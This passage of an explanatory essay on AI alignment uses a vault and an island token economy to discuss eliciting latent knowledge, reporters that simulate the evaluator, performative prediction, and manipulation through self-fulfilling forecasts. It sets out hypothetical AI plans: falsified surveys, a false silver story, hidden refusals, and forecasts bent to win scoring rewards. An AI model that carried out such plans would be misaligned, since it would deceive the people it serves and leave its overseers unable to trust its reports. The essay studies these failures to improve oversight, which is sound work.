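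The designers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in words. They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell exactly what happened. They hope it will still answer correctly when a stronger AI does things people can't follow.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. Suppose a person thinks of the diamond as being in one of a few places, such as the vault or a robber's pack, while the predictor tracks what is at every point in space. A direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's points and gives its location in the person's terms. A human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe. Both reporters give the same answers in the easy cases, because the person would be right. After a swap too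 subtle for people to notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

Training may even favour the human simulator. If the people who label the easy cases make a mistake, the simulator repeats it and scores better than the translator, whose correct answer is marked wrong.

Christiano and colleagues test possible remedies as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who looks for a case where it fails. The breaker can answer each remedy with a reporter that simulates a better-informed observer. For example, the builder might have someone secretly tamper with the vault and then label the footage herself, since she knows what she did even if other people would miss it. The breaker then proposes a reporter that simulates someone who checks for every trick a person could think of. This reporter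 passes the new training but misses a trick based on physics that nobody knows. If AI assistants teach people more physics, a reporter can simulate the better-educated people.

When the report came out, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested techniques for steering models on tasks that people can't supervise, and found none that performed reliably on three realistic challenges. A model that simulates its evaluator would be harmless if the evaluator were never wrong. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under many different qualities of oversight, so that in use it can answer as it would for an ideal evaluator.

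### What the impossibility theorem proves

Friedl and colleagues make the problem precise with causal influence diagrams. A variable is observable for someone making a decision if the diagram has an arrow from it to the decision, and latent otherwise. The same variable can be latent for one person and observable for another. Astronomers worked out Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet was latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. In ELK, "latent" means latent for the person asking the question. The AI system may not observe the variable either, but it may be better than the person at inferring its value.

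Suppose a question asks for the value of a variable Y, and let o stand for everything the system observes when it answers. The answer y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if no other value seems more probable to the system:

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ.

These probabilities come from the system's own model of the world, which may be wrong. A football referee who repeats a linesman's mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honest and truthful answers are the same for a system that is capable enough and observes enough to settle the question.

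During training, an evaluator makes a best guess about Y and gives a reward of 1 if the system's answer matches it. A system that always answers with the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator, which is the human simulator generalised to evaluators that may not be human. The proof that training can produce one runs as follows:

1. Define two goals. One is to give the answer that is most probably true, and the other is to give the answer that matches the evaluator's guess.
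2. Assume that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. The same answers then achieve both goals in every training case.
3. Consider a system that matches the evaluator's guess in every possible situation. In training, it performs exactly as well as an honest system.
4. If the training method is indifferent between systems that perform perfectly in training, it may produce this one.
5. Assume that the evaluator makes a mistake in some situation outside training. The system gives the mistaken answer there, even if its own model of the world favours the correct one.

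So no such method can guarantee an honest system, even if all the training feedback is correct, although such a method could still produce one. This argument also assumes that nothing in the method favors the honest system, and a method that examined a system's internal workings might have a basis for selecting the honest one.

Friedl and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion, that if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every system that performs perfectly is an evaluation simulator. Suppose only 60 islanders accept tokens and the evaluator is the fisherman who thinks 90 do. He rewards the answer that the tokens are money. A system that can predict his mistake has to repeat it to earn the reward.

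The theorem about predictable mistakes and the one about honesty and truth both assume that the system's answer doesn't affect anything else that bears on the reward. This could fail if the islanders heard the answer and it changed what they accepted. The impossibility theorem doesn't rely on that assumption.

### Three evaluators on the island

For the tokens, Y is "yes" if at least 80 of the 100 islanders accept them and "no" otherwise. How far the theorem applies depends on who evaluates the answers.

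An overseer from outside the community is in the same position as the vault's owner. She sees the survey result but not the islanders' attitudes, so the tokens' status is latent for her. Under the false-survey plan, a direct translator answers that the tokens are not money, while a simulator of the overseer answers that they are.

If the evaluator is one of the islanders, her own acceptance helps determine the correct answer. Friedl and colleagues' definitions allow this, because an arrow can lead from her acceptance to Y, as from everyone else's. But her acceptance is rarely decisive. If the number of other islanders who accept the tokens were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, hers would decide the tokens' status one time in a hundred. In the other cases, the tokens' status is as independent of her as the diamond's location, and a false survey can deceive her about it.

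When the whole community evaluates the answer, its reliability depends on the method. If the islanders vote on whether the tokens are money, they can all misjudge how many people accept them. If instead each islander who accepts tokens raises a hand and somebody counts the hands, then, as long as people raise their hands sincerely, the community observes everything that determines Y, and the tokens' status is not latent for it.

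| Evaluator | Basis for the judgement | Simulator's answer under the false-survey plan | Direct translator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside overseer | Survey | Yes | No |
| One islander who is shown the survey | Survey and her own acceptance | Yes | No |
| Community voting on whether tokens are money | Impressions of the market | Yes, if most overestimate acceptance | No |
| Community counting hands | Everyone's acceptance | No | No |

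A count of hands gives the right answer only about the present. The vault's system predicts the results of its actions before it takes them, and a system on the island could do the same. Suppose it shows the islanders predicted footage of next month's market, along with a predicted survey result of 85. They can't yet count the hands that people will raise next month. If the predicted result is false, they may judge that the tokens will be money when only 60 people will accept them. The two reporters then differ again, even though the evaluators are the same people whose attitudes will determine the answer.

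In a more extreme case, the evaluator's verdict would make the answer true, as in Hart's game of scorer's discretion. A diagram can represent this with an arrow from the verdict to Y and a rule that sets Y equal to the verdict. The arrows can't form a loop, so the evaluator can't base the verdict on evidence that Y produces. Simulating such an evaluator always gives the true answer.

Without impossible interventions, the last step in the proof of Friedl and colleagues' theorem fails, because the evaluator is never wrong about Y. Their definitions allow someone to intervene on Y and give it a different value from the verdict, but this describes an impossible situation, like the island where tokens are money although only 60 people accept them. An honest answer about Y is easy to obtain in this case, but the evaluator learns from it only what it has already decided.

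### Why a truthful "yes" raises no alarm

The two reporters agree under the false-story plan, even for the outside overseer. The direct translator answers that the tokens are money because 85 people accept them. The simulator gives the same answer because the overseer would believe the survey. Both reporters also answer "yes" under the no-lie and real-reserve plans.

An honest answer is useful to the vault's owner because it can contradict the footage. On the 2,000 islands, a perfect reporter would contradict half of the good surveys under the false-survey plan. Under the false-story plan, it would contradict only 5 of the 1,810 good surveys, all of them ordinary survey errors. It would contradict the same number under the real-reserve plan.

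The "yes" would not count as a failure by Christiano and colleagues' standard either. To show that a method for ELK fails, the breaker has to find an answer that is unambiguously wrong even though the system understood the question and knew the correct answer. The question should also be about something "out there" in the world with effects that people can observe. Acceptance fits this description for the outside overseer because it affects who sells fish for tokens. The reporter understood her question and answered it correctly. An ideal evaluator of the kind *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* aims for would give the same answer.

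Even so, a true answer can leave the person who asked with a false belief. Searle says people commonly think that money needs backing, and many islanders may think so too. An islander who hears that the tokens are money may therefore conclude that the storehouse holds silver.

Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar problem in which an AI knows about viruses but its overseers think miasma, or bad air, causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to answer that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people explain by miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the AI should answer that miasma wasn't the cause. They don't regard such cases as good tests, because the concept of miasma is too confused for questions about it to have clear answers.

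If the same approach were applied to the tokens, the reporter would use "money" for whatever people reliably take in payment. It would answer "yes" even if the islander thought that money had to have backing. But if by "money" she means something that people accept and that has backing, the right answer is "no". Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each question refers unambiguously to a variable that people and the system share. On the island, somebody would have to check that assumption.

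### Asking about something else

The obvious remedy is to ask more questions. Suppose the overseer has a direct translator, so every answer is honest and, for simplicity, true.

| Question | False-survey | Register | False-story | No-lie | Real-reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the tokens money? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did anyone alter the survey? | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Did anyone overwrite the register? | No | Yes | No | No | No |
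| Can islanders exchange tokens for silver? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Has anyone told the islanders something false about the tokens? | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Why do at least 80 people accept tokens? | They don't | They don't | They expect silver, and expect others to accept | They have seen others accept | They expect silver, and expect others to accept |

With an honest answer to the silver question, the overseer doesn't have to check the storehouse herself. But a "no" reveals the lie only if she has heard what the islanders believe, because there is also no silver under the no-lie plan, where nobody promised any. An honest answer to the question about false statements would also reveal a lie about something she hadn't thought of, such as a forged order from the island's council.

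Both questions are about separate facts, so they raise the full difficulty of ELK. If the overseer believes the silver story, a human simulator will answer that there is silver. Only a direct translator would reliably expose the lie. Solving ELK would therefore help against the false-story plan, but the overseer would still have to ask about something other than the goal she set.

People have the same reasons for accepting the tokens under the false-story and real-reserve plans, so asking why they accept them is not enough to tell the plans apart. The overseer also has to ask whether they are right to expect silver. Friedl and colleagues restrict their formal treatment to questions about the values of variables, and mention questions about causes as a possible extension. Their theorems therefore don't cover the "why" question, although an overseer could still ask it.

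No simple factual question exposes the no-lie plan. If we ask whether the fisherman really bought a net with tokens, or whether the popular neighbour really accepted them, the honest answer is "yes", just as it would be if the use of tokens had spread without the system's help.

The overseer can find out more by comparing several answers. Suppose people offer tokens 100 times in a week and sellers refuse 40 of the offers. The system shows one doubtful islander ten offers, all successful. If the overseer asks how many offers sellers refused that week and how many refusals this islander saw, the answers are 40 and none, so the overseer learns that what she saw was unrepresentative. But a trader who hangs a "tokens welcome" sign on his stall also shows people only what suits him, and someone who announces a real silver reserve may not mention the shopkeeper who refuses tokens. The overseer can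 tell from the answers that selection took place, but somebody still has to decide how much selection is acceptable.

She could instead ask whether the system chose what people saw in order to raise the number who accept tokens. The honest answer is "yes" under the no-lie plan, and under the real-reserve plan too if the system publicised the silver for that reason. Such questions about purpose are also harder for ELK. Christiano and colleagues consider it an advantage that their vault questions are about the outside world and not what the AI is "trying" to do.

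### What narrow elicitation leaves out

Christiano and colleagues aim only for what they call narrow elicitation, which means getting correct answers to questions that already make sense to people, in cases where anyone who understood what was happening would agree on the answer. They don't require the system to explain events beyond human understanding, and would accept "chance" as its description of them. They think this may be enough to use powerful AI safely, because people who stay safe can leave harder questions about what they want to their wiser future selves.

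They use two examples to show when a system may leave hidden tampering out of its explanation. In the first, Alice asks Bob for a random number, and tiny machines in his brain cause him to say "7". People expect no explanation except chance, so the system may call it chance. In the second, Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and he says "Paris" because a machine has replaced the part of his brain that would normally recall the answer. People would explain that answer by saying that Bob learned it, and it would be plainly wrong for the system to give that explanation.

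The two manipulative plans seem to fall on different sides of this line. Under the false-story plan, an islander would say she accepts tokens because she can exchange them for silver, and a reporter that confirmed this would be wrong. Under the no-lie plan, she would say she accepts them because she has seen her neighbours use them. That explanation is correct, so narrow elicitation gives the reporter no reason to correct her.

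In another of Christiano and colleagues' border cases, an AI has to put a strawberry on a plate and builds one out of atoms. It may be unclear whether the result is really a strawberry, but people can learn more if they keep asking why it is the way it is. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The built strawberry has no such plant in its history.

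If the islanders already used the tokens as money and asked the system to keep them in use, the same method might work. The overseer could trace people's acceptance back to before the system arrived and look for anything that had interfered with it since. But on the island the system's task is to create acceptance that doesn't yet exist, so the acceptance of the 25 new people traces back to the system under all three plans, the false-story, the no-lie and the real-reserve. Although someone who wants a strawberry can insist on one from a plant, someone who wants 25 more people to accept tokens can't require that their acceptance predate the system.

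Christiano and colleagues say that subtle manipulation is outside the scope of narrow ELK. A woman who could see herself a day from now could tell whether she had eaten or been shot, but not necessarily whether a clever talker had led her to a view she wouldn't really endorse. They considered a more ambitious form of ELK that would report such influences, but concluded that the methods they were exploring probably couldn't achieve it. They hope to deal with manipulation separately, by comparing many possible futures instead of asking the system about it.

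It makes sense to treat manipulation as a separate problem in the vault example, because a guard's opinion doesn't keep the diamond on the shelf. That separation is harder to justify in the island example, where manipulation is one of the main ways to reach the goal.

The no-lie plan, as described so far, is simple enough for people to understand. An overseer who thought to ask whether the system had hidden the shopkeeper's refusal would get a clear "yes". A more capable system might not need to hide anything. It might predict that a certain islander will start accepting tokens, for reasons no person could follow, if she sees a net change hands at dusk two days after a good catch, and then arrange for her to see that. If the overseer asks why the islander changed her mind, a reporter that meets the standard of narrow elicitation may answer that it was chance.

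## Beliefs and statements that make themselves true

The false-story plan depends on inventing a storehouse, and the no-lie plan depends on controlling what people see. But if some islanders accept tokens only because they expect others to, the system may be able to turn the tokens into money just by answering a question truthfully.

### Two numbers that confirm themselves

Suppose that, of 100 islanders, 60 accept tokens whatever anyone else does, 15 never accept them, and 25 accept them only if they expect at least 80 islanders to accept them. This last policy is sensible, since a token is of little use to someone who can't pass it on.

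If the 25 expect fewer than 80 people to accept tokens, they refuse them. Only 60 people accept tokens, so the 25 are right. If they expect at least 80, they accept them, which brings the total to 85, and they are right again. An expectation of either 60 or 85 is self-confirming because it leads people to act in a way that produces that number.

Numbers in between don't last. Suppose some of the 25 hear that tokens are catching on, and that everyone then expects each month's total to match the previous month's.

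| How many of the 25 expect at least 80 | Total who accept this month | Total who accept next month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 70 | 60 |
| 19 | 79 | 60 |
| 20 | 80 | 85 |
| 25 | 85 | 85 |

If 19 of the 25 believe the news, they find that too few people take their tokens, and they go back to refusing tokens themselves. If 20 believe it, the tokens become money and the last five join in. The process also works in reverse. If 85 people accept tokens and six of the 25 lose confidence, the total drops to 79 and the other 19 soon stop as well.

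A false survey result of 85 would therefore come true if the system published it and the 25 believed it. Pluralistic ignorance could have the same effect if the 25 all shared the fisherman's mistaken belief that 90 people accept tokens.

### One question with two accurate answers

Now suppose the islanders ask the AI system in public, "Will the tokens be money next month?" and believe whatever it answers. If it answers "yes", the 25 expect at least 80 people to accept tokens, so they accept them too. That makes 85 people, and the tokens are money. If it answers "no", the 25 refuse, only 60 people accept tokens, and the tokens are not money. Either answer is accurate, and either is honest, because a system that understands the islanders will believe whichever answer it has given.

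By contrast, a camera's report doesn't move the diamond, however many people believe it. In ELK's terms, a direct translator has only one correct answer about where the diamond is now, but two possible correct answers about next month's tokens.

Forecasts can also affect physical facts. If guards hear that someone will steal the diamond tonight, they may add a lock and prevent the theft. But the forecast affects the diamond only if somebody acts to protect or take it, whereas on the island the listeners' change of mind is itself the change in the fact.

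The effect depends on who hears the answer. If the system tells only the overseer, the 25 go on expecting fewer than 80, and "no" is the only accurate answer. If the whole island hears it, either answer would be accurate and honest, so the system must choose on other grounds. A system told to make the tokens money will answer "yes", and it will have done so without lying, hiding anyone's refusal or tampering with the survey.

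Few people would call it manipulation if a mayor made the same announcement. The mayor would be choosing between two futures for the island. The system is making the same choice, even though the islanders think they have asked it for a fact. It could instead tell them that the tokens will be money if the islanders expect them to be, and won't be otherwise. That answer is also accurate, and it leaves the choice to the islanders.

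### The bank that fails because people expect it to

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, quotes his definition, in which a false view of a situation leads to new behaviour that "makes the originally false conception come true". Merton illustrated this with an invented bank that was flourishing in 1932. One day an unusually large crowd happens to arrive, people begin to fear that the bank is in trouble, and their withdrawals ruin it.

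If the system tells the islanders today that the tokens are already money, that statement fits Merton's definition, because only 60 people accept the tokens and the statement is false until people believe it. The forecast about next month doesn't quite fit, because it was never false.

Merton called the aftermath of such a prophecy a "reign of error". *The Sociology Everyone Knows* (Everyday Sociology Blog, 2019) explains that people can treat everything that follows as proof that the prediction was correct. An overseer who judged the system by its record would make a similar mistake. She would see that its forecasts about tokens always came true and might trust it more, which would give its next forecast more influence.

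Economists can explain bank runs even when every depositor acts sensibly. Diamond and Dybvig, in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), showed that ordinary deposit contracts have several equilibria, or self-sustaining patterns of behaviour, one of which is a run. This can happen even at a bank whose assets are worth more than its debts, because the bank can't sell its loans quickly at a good price. Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* adds that the first depositors to withdraw are paid in full, while latecomers may get nothing.

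A simplified example shows both equilibria. Suppose 100 depositors each put $100 in a bank, which keeps $2,000 in cash and lends out $8,000. The loans will bring in $9,600 if the bank holds them for a year, but only $4,000 if it sells them today. Twenty depositors need their money now, and the other 80 can wait and share what is left.

If only those 20 withdraw, the cash covers them and the others get $120 each next year, so a depositor who expects this is better off waiting. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank raises $6,000, the first 60 people in the queue get $100 each, and the rest get nothing. A depositor who expects that is better off joining the queue. Waiting still pays about $101 with 31 withdrawals, but only about $99 with 32. So if 12 more people withdraw out of fear, the others have a reason to follow them.

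In Diamond and Dybvig's model, runs do real economic damage and don't merely reflect other problems. They also found that government deposit insurance can improve on the contracts banks could offer alone. In the example, if $100 is guaranteed, a depositor who doesn't need her money yet loses nothing by waiting, so fear no longer gives her a reason to run. A real silver reserve might do the same for the tokens. If the 25 would accept a token for its silver whatever they expected of their neighbours, only 85 would be self-confirming. A false promise of silver would have the same effect as long as the 25 believed it.

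The depositors' fears cause withdrawals, which ruin the bank by forcing it to sell its loans cheaply. The fears don't change whether borrowers can repay those loans. With the tokens, by contrast, nothing further has to happen once the islanders' expectations have led them to accept the tokens as money.

### Forecasts that retraining leaves alone

Machine-learning researchers study the same kind of feedback under the name performative prediction, which covers any prediction that influences the outcome it predicts. In an example from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, so the bank charges her a high interest rate. The higher payments make her more likely to default.

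Let θ stand for a model's settings, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people act on that model's predictions. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a case z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* gives the lowest expected ℓ(z; θ) of any θ, when z comes from D(θ*).

A stable model predicts at least as well as any other model would in the world it has helped produce. If engineers retrain it on data from that world, they get the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues contrast a stable model with a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest loss when each model is judged in the world it would produce.

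On the island, let θ be a published forecast of how many people will accept tokens, and let the loss be its squared error. If the 25 believe the forecast, 85 people accept tokens when θ is at least 80, and 60 do when it is lower. Forecasts of 60 and 85 are both stable, and each is optimal because its loss is zero. A forecaster who starts at 70 sees 60 people accept tokens and changes the forecast to 60, while one who starts at 82 sees 85 and changes it to 85. Retraining on honest data therefore leads to whichever of the two stable forecasts is on the same side of 80 as the first guess.

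*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives conditions under which retraining leads to a single stable point. The loss has to be smooth and curve upwards strongly enough, and people's response to the model has to be mild:

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far outcomes move when the model moves by one unit, γ is the loss's minimum curvature, and β limits how quickly the loss's slope can change. For squared error, γ/β is 1, so the guarantee requires outcomes to move less than the forecast does. On the island, raising the forecast from 79 to 80 moves the outcome by 25, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

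A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem whose only stable model has the highest loss of any model when each is evaluated under the conditions it produces.

The model with the lowest loss is not always the most accurate either. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the prediction. Suppose that, in one type of case, the chance of heads is 70 per cent plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50 per cent. A prediction of 75 per cent is exactly right, because it makes the chance 75 per cent. But a prediction of about 83 per cent has a lower expected squared error, although it makes the chance only about 77 per cent. The higher prediction is less accurate, but it makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the expected error by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

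### Paying a forecaster for accuracy

A developer could try to keep a forecasting system honest by rewarding it with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster's expected score is highest when it reports the probability it believes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on these rules assumes the forecast doesn't affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) showed that when forecasts do affect events, proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions. He also constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this problem in the model he studied.

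In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. If p is the reported probability and f(p) is the probability that results from the report, an honest forecast is a fixed point, where f(p) = p. If f is continuous, at least one honest forecast exists.

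In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run after a report of p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The AI therefore has three honest forecasts: 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Suppose its developers use the quadratic scoring rule, a standard proper rule. If q is the actual probability of a run, the expected score is

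2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] − p² − (1 − p)².

| Reported probability of a run | Actual probability after the report | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

An AI that maximises this score will report that a run is certain. The report is false, and it makes a run more likely than any other report would.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring report is almost never exactly honest. For questions with two possible answers, they found scoring rules that bring it as close to honesty as the designer likes, but the penalty for a given error then has to vary enormously from one probability to another. No rule can do this for questions with three or more answers. Even a forecaster limited to honest reports would be biased towards extreme ones, because proper scoring rules give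 them higher scores. In the bank example, 10 and 90 per cent both score higher than 60.

The island's two answers score equally well if the system is certain how people will respond. If it is less certain, the score can favour whichever answer is easier to predict. Suppose an honest forecast of 90 per cent leads to a 90 per cent chance that the tokens become money, and one of 1 per cent leads to a 1 per cent chance. Under the quadratic rule, these forecasts score 0.82 and about 0.98. A system rewarded only for accuracy would therefore talk the islanders out of using tokens, even if everyone would be better off with money.

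Oesterheld and colleagues recommend training methods that treat the outcome's probability as fixed while the system chooses its forecast, much as repeated retraining does. The system then has no incentive to steer people towards one honest forecast over another, and the forecast it ends up with depends on where it started. For example, if 60 people on an island now accept tokens, the number would probably stay at 60.

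### How large a minority can overturn a convention

These models assume that people act on what they expect of others. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether a minority could change a real group's convention by changing what its members expected. They recruited 194 people online and put them in 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two people saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it without seeing each other's choice. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each person then got a new partner.

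Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. Where confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the group, an average of only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name by the end. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent. In the groups with 25 to 27 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the others adopted the new name, and with 31 per cent all of them did. In one comparison, adding a single confederate was enough to make a failing minority succeed.

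Centola and colleagues' model helps explain why the change is so sudden. It assumes that people choose the name that would have worked most often in their recent rounds, and a memory of about 12 rounds fits the subjects' behaviour. Suppose everyone except the confederates still uses the old name. If confederates make up 15 per cent of a member's possible partners, the chance that at least 7 of her last 12 partners used the new name is about 1 in 1,500. At 25 per cent, it is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches makes others more likely to encounter the new name, so a small difference at the start can decide the outcome.

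The name the group uses is a small social fact. The confederates changed it without arguing or lying, by using another name until people expected others to use it too. But the conventions were only minutes old and nobody was attached to them. Centola and colleagues caution that 25 per cent is not a universal threshold.

### Conventions and opinions among AI agents

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models instead of people, usually 24 copies of one model paired at random. Each copy picked a letter from a list of ten, gained 100 points if its partner picked the same one, and lost 50 if not. It could see its last five rounds. For all four models tested, the copies settled on a shared letter, in three cases within 15 rounds.

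The minority needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. With one model, a single agent in a population of 48 (2 per cent) was enough. With another, groups abandoned one of the letters without any committed minority. Ashery and colleagues do not treat these agents as stand-ins for people, and the wide range is a good reason not to. The agents' shared practice changed, but whether it counts as a social fact depends on whether a convention needs attitudes and whether such models have them.

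In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online debate among 200 language-model agents with profiles based on Reddit users. They added 80 agents that always argued against the initial majority. After 50 rounds, they compared the 200 agents' posts with those from a simulation without the added agents.

| Topic | Position the 80 agents argued for | Share holding it without them | Share holding it with them |
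|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | For | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

In further tests on abortion, adding 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, but adding 40 did. The changes were in the mix of opinions that simulated users expressed, and no real person changed her mind. Even if the figures held for real people, a third of them opposing capitalism would not by itself change who owned what.

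### AI persuasion of real people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the studies of opinion, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

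The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues and were paid to research them. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

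The AI's advantage seems to come from how many claims it can fit into a conversation. Unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when restricted. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were largely unable to tell them apart. These are correlations, but they suggest that a system that invented a silver reserve would persuade at least as many islanders as one that described a real reserve.

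In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

| Experiment | Human subjects? | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Centola and colleagues | Yes | A group's convention |
| Ashery and colleagues | No | A shared practice among AI agents |
| He and colleagues | No | Opinions expressed by simulated users |
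| Hackenburg and colleagues | Yes | Individual opinions and donations |

None of these experiments had an AI system change a convention among people, as the island's system must, so combining their results is guesswork. But how persuasion fades suggests why a convention might be easier to change than it seems. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

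If the 25 islanders accepted tokens only because they remembered what the system told them, a similar decline would leave about four of them doing so. The total would be about 64, and the tokens would no longer be money. But if they accept tokens because they expect others to, the system's forecast has to convince them only until they see 85 people accepting them. He and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulation. When they removed the 80 agents after 10 rounds, opinions soon moved back towards where they would otherwise have been, but when they waited until round 30, the shift lasted. Even if all the islanders had forgotten the forecast a year later, the 25 would still have a good reason to accept tokens, because everyone they trade with can see that 85 people do.

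## Which safeguards carry over, and what would have to be added

If the islanders end up with working money and a good reason to accept it, it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong. Central banks also try to shape what people expect of money. In July 2012 Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, promised that the bank would do whatever it took to preserve the euro. Borrowing costs in Spain and Italy fell. As on the island, expectations produced most of the effect, and the bank never had to use the bond-buying programme it announced that September.

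But the bank could create the euros it was promising to spend, so an investor who checked would have found that it could keep its promise, whereas an islander who checks the false story finds an empty storehouse. This suggests a disclosure test: would at least 80 islanders have come to accept tokens if they had known how the system was influencing them?

The false-story plan fails this test, because people who know the storehouse is empty won't accept tokens for their silver. The real-reserve plan passes, because knowing why the system put the silver there doesn't make it any less real. The no-lie plan probably fails, because an islander who knew the system was hiding refusals would give less weight to the successful trades it showed her. A trader's "tokens welcome" sign passes, because everybody knows why traders put up signs.

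The test has to be based on what people would have done before tokens caught on. Once 85 islanders accept tokens, each has a good reason to continue, and many would continue even if the system confessed. If a confession at that point were enough to pass the test, the system could lie to get tokens accepted and then pass by confessing.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Philosophers have mostly explained manipulation in one of three ways: as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

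Hypnosis is a clear case of influence that bypasses reason. The false story is not, because an islander who believes in the silver can still reason well from that belief. The no-lie plan bypasses an islander's reason if repetition only makes tokens feel familiar, but not if she counts the trades she has seen and concludes from them that tokens are useful.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gives someone a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or a misplaced fear. The false story clearly qualifies, and so does the no-lie plan, at least at first. Someone who has seen ten offers of tokens and no refusals will think that sellers rarely refuse, when they refuse 40 offers in 100.

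That mistake can cause large losses. For example, the fisherman gives up a fish worth 4 to him for a token that buys rope worth 5 if the seller accepts it. While 60 of the 100 islanders accept tokens, a token is worth 3 to him on average, so he loses 1 on each trade. When 85 accept them, it is worth 4.25 and he gains 0.25, so he needs four later trades to make up for each earlier one. His belief that the trade was worthwhile was false when he formed it, and it became true because enough people acted on the same mistake.

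The pressure account covers nagging, guilt and the threat of disapproval. The no-lie plan uses a popular neighbour, but nobody penalises an islander who refuses tokens. A government exerts far more pressure when it demands taxes in its own currency, though it does so openly and by law.

Trickery is therefore the clearest reason to object to the no-lie plan. But it is a fault in how the system treats the islanders, and safeguards against corrupted signals mostly protect the system's goal or the person who judges its work.

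### Goals about the world instead of the signal

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) defends his proposal to define an agent's utility over its model of the world rather than its observations. When such an agent considers using a delusion box, its model predicts that the box will change its observations but not the world, so the agent has nothing to gain. Hibbard compares this with his own reasons for not taking methamphetamine, since he can foresee that addiction would stop him valuing his health and family, which he values now.

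Everitt and colleagues analyse a version in which the reward function takes the agent's beliefs as its input. The function has to match how the agent encodes those beliefs. Suppose the pair of numbers (0.9, 0.1) means that the system is 90 per cent confident the tokens are money. If retraining reverses the order of the numbers, the same pair means it is 90 per cent confident they aren't. An unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite of what its designers wanted.

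This approach works against the false-survey plan, because the system's own model still contains 60 people who accept tokens. Under the false-story plan, the model correctly contains 85, so the reward is 1. Hibbard points out that his method needs an accurate model, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. But an accurate model of the islanders doesn't protect against the false-story plan, and it helps the system predict which story will convince them.

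The register plan has its own remedy. The system simulates the result of each plan and scores it with its current reward function, so a future in which the register holds 1 but the survey still gives 60 scores 0.

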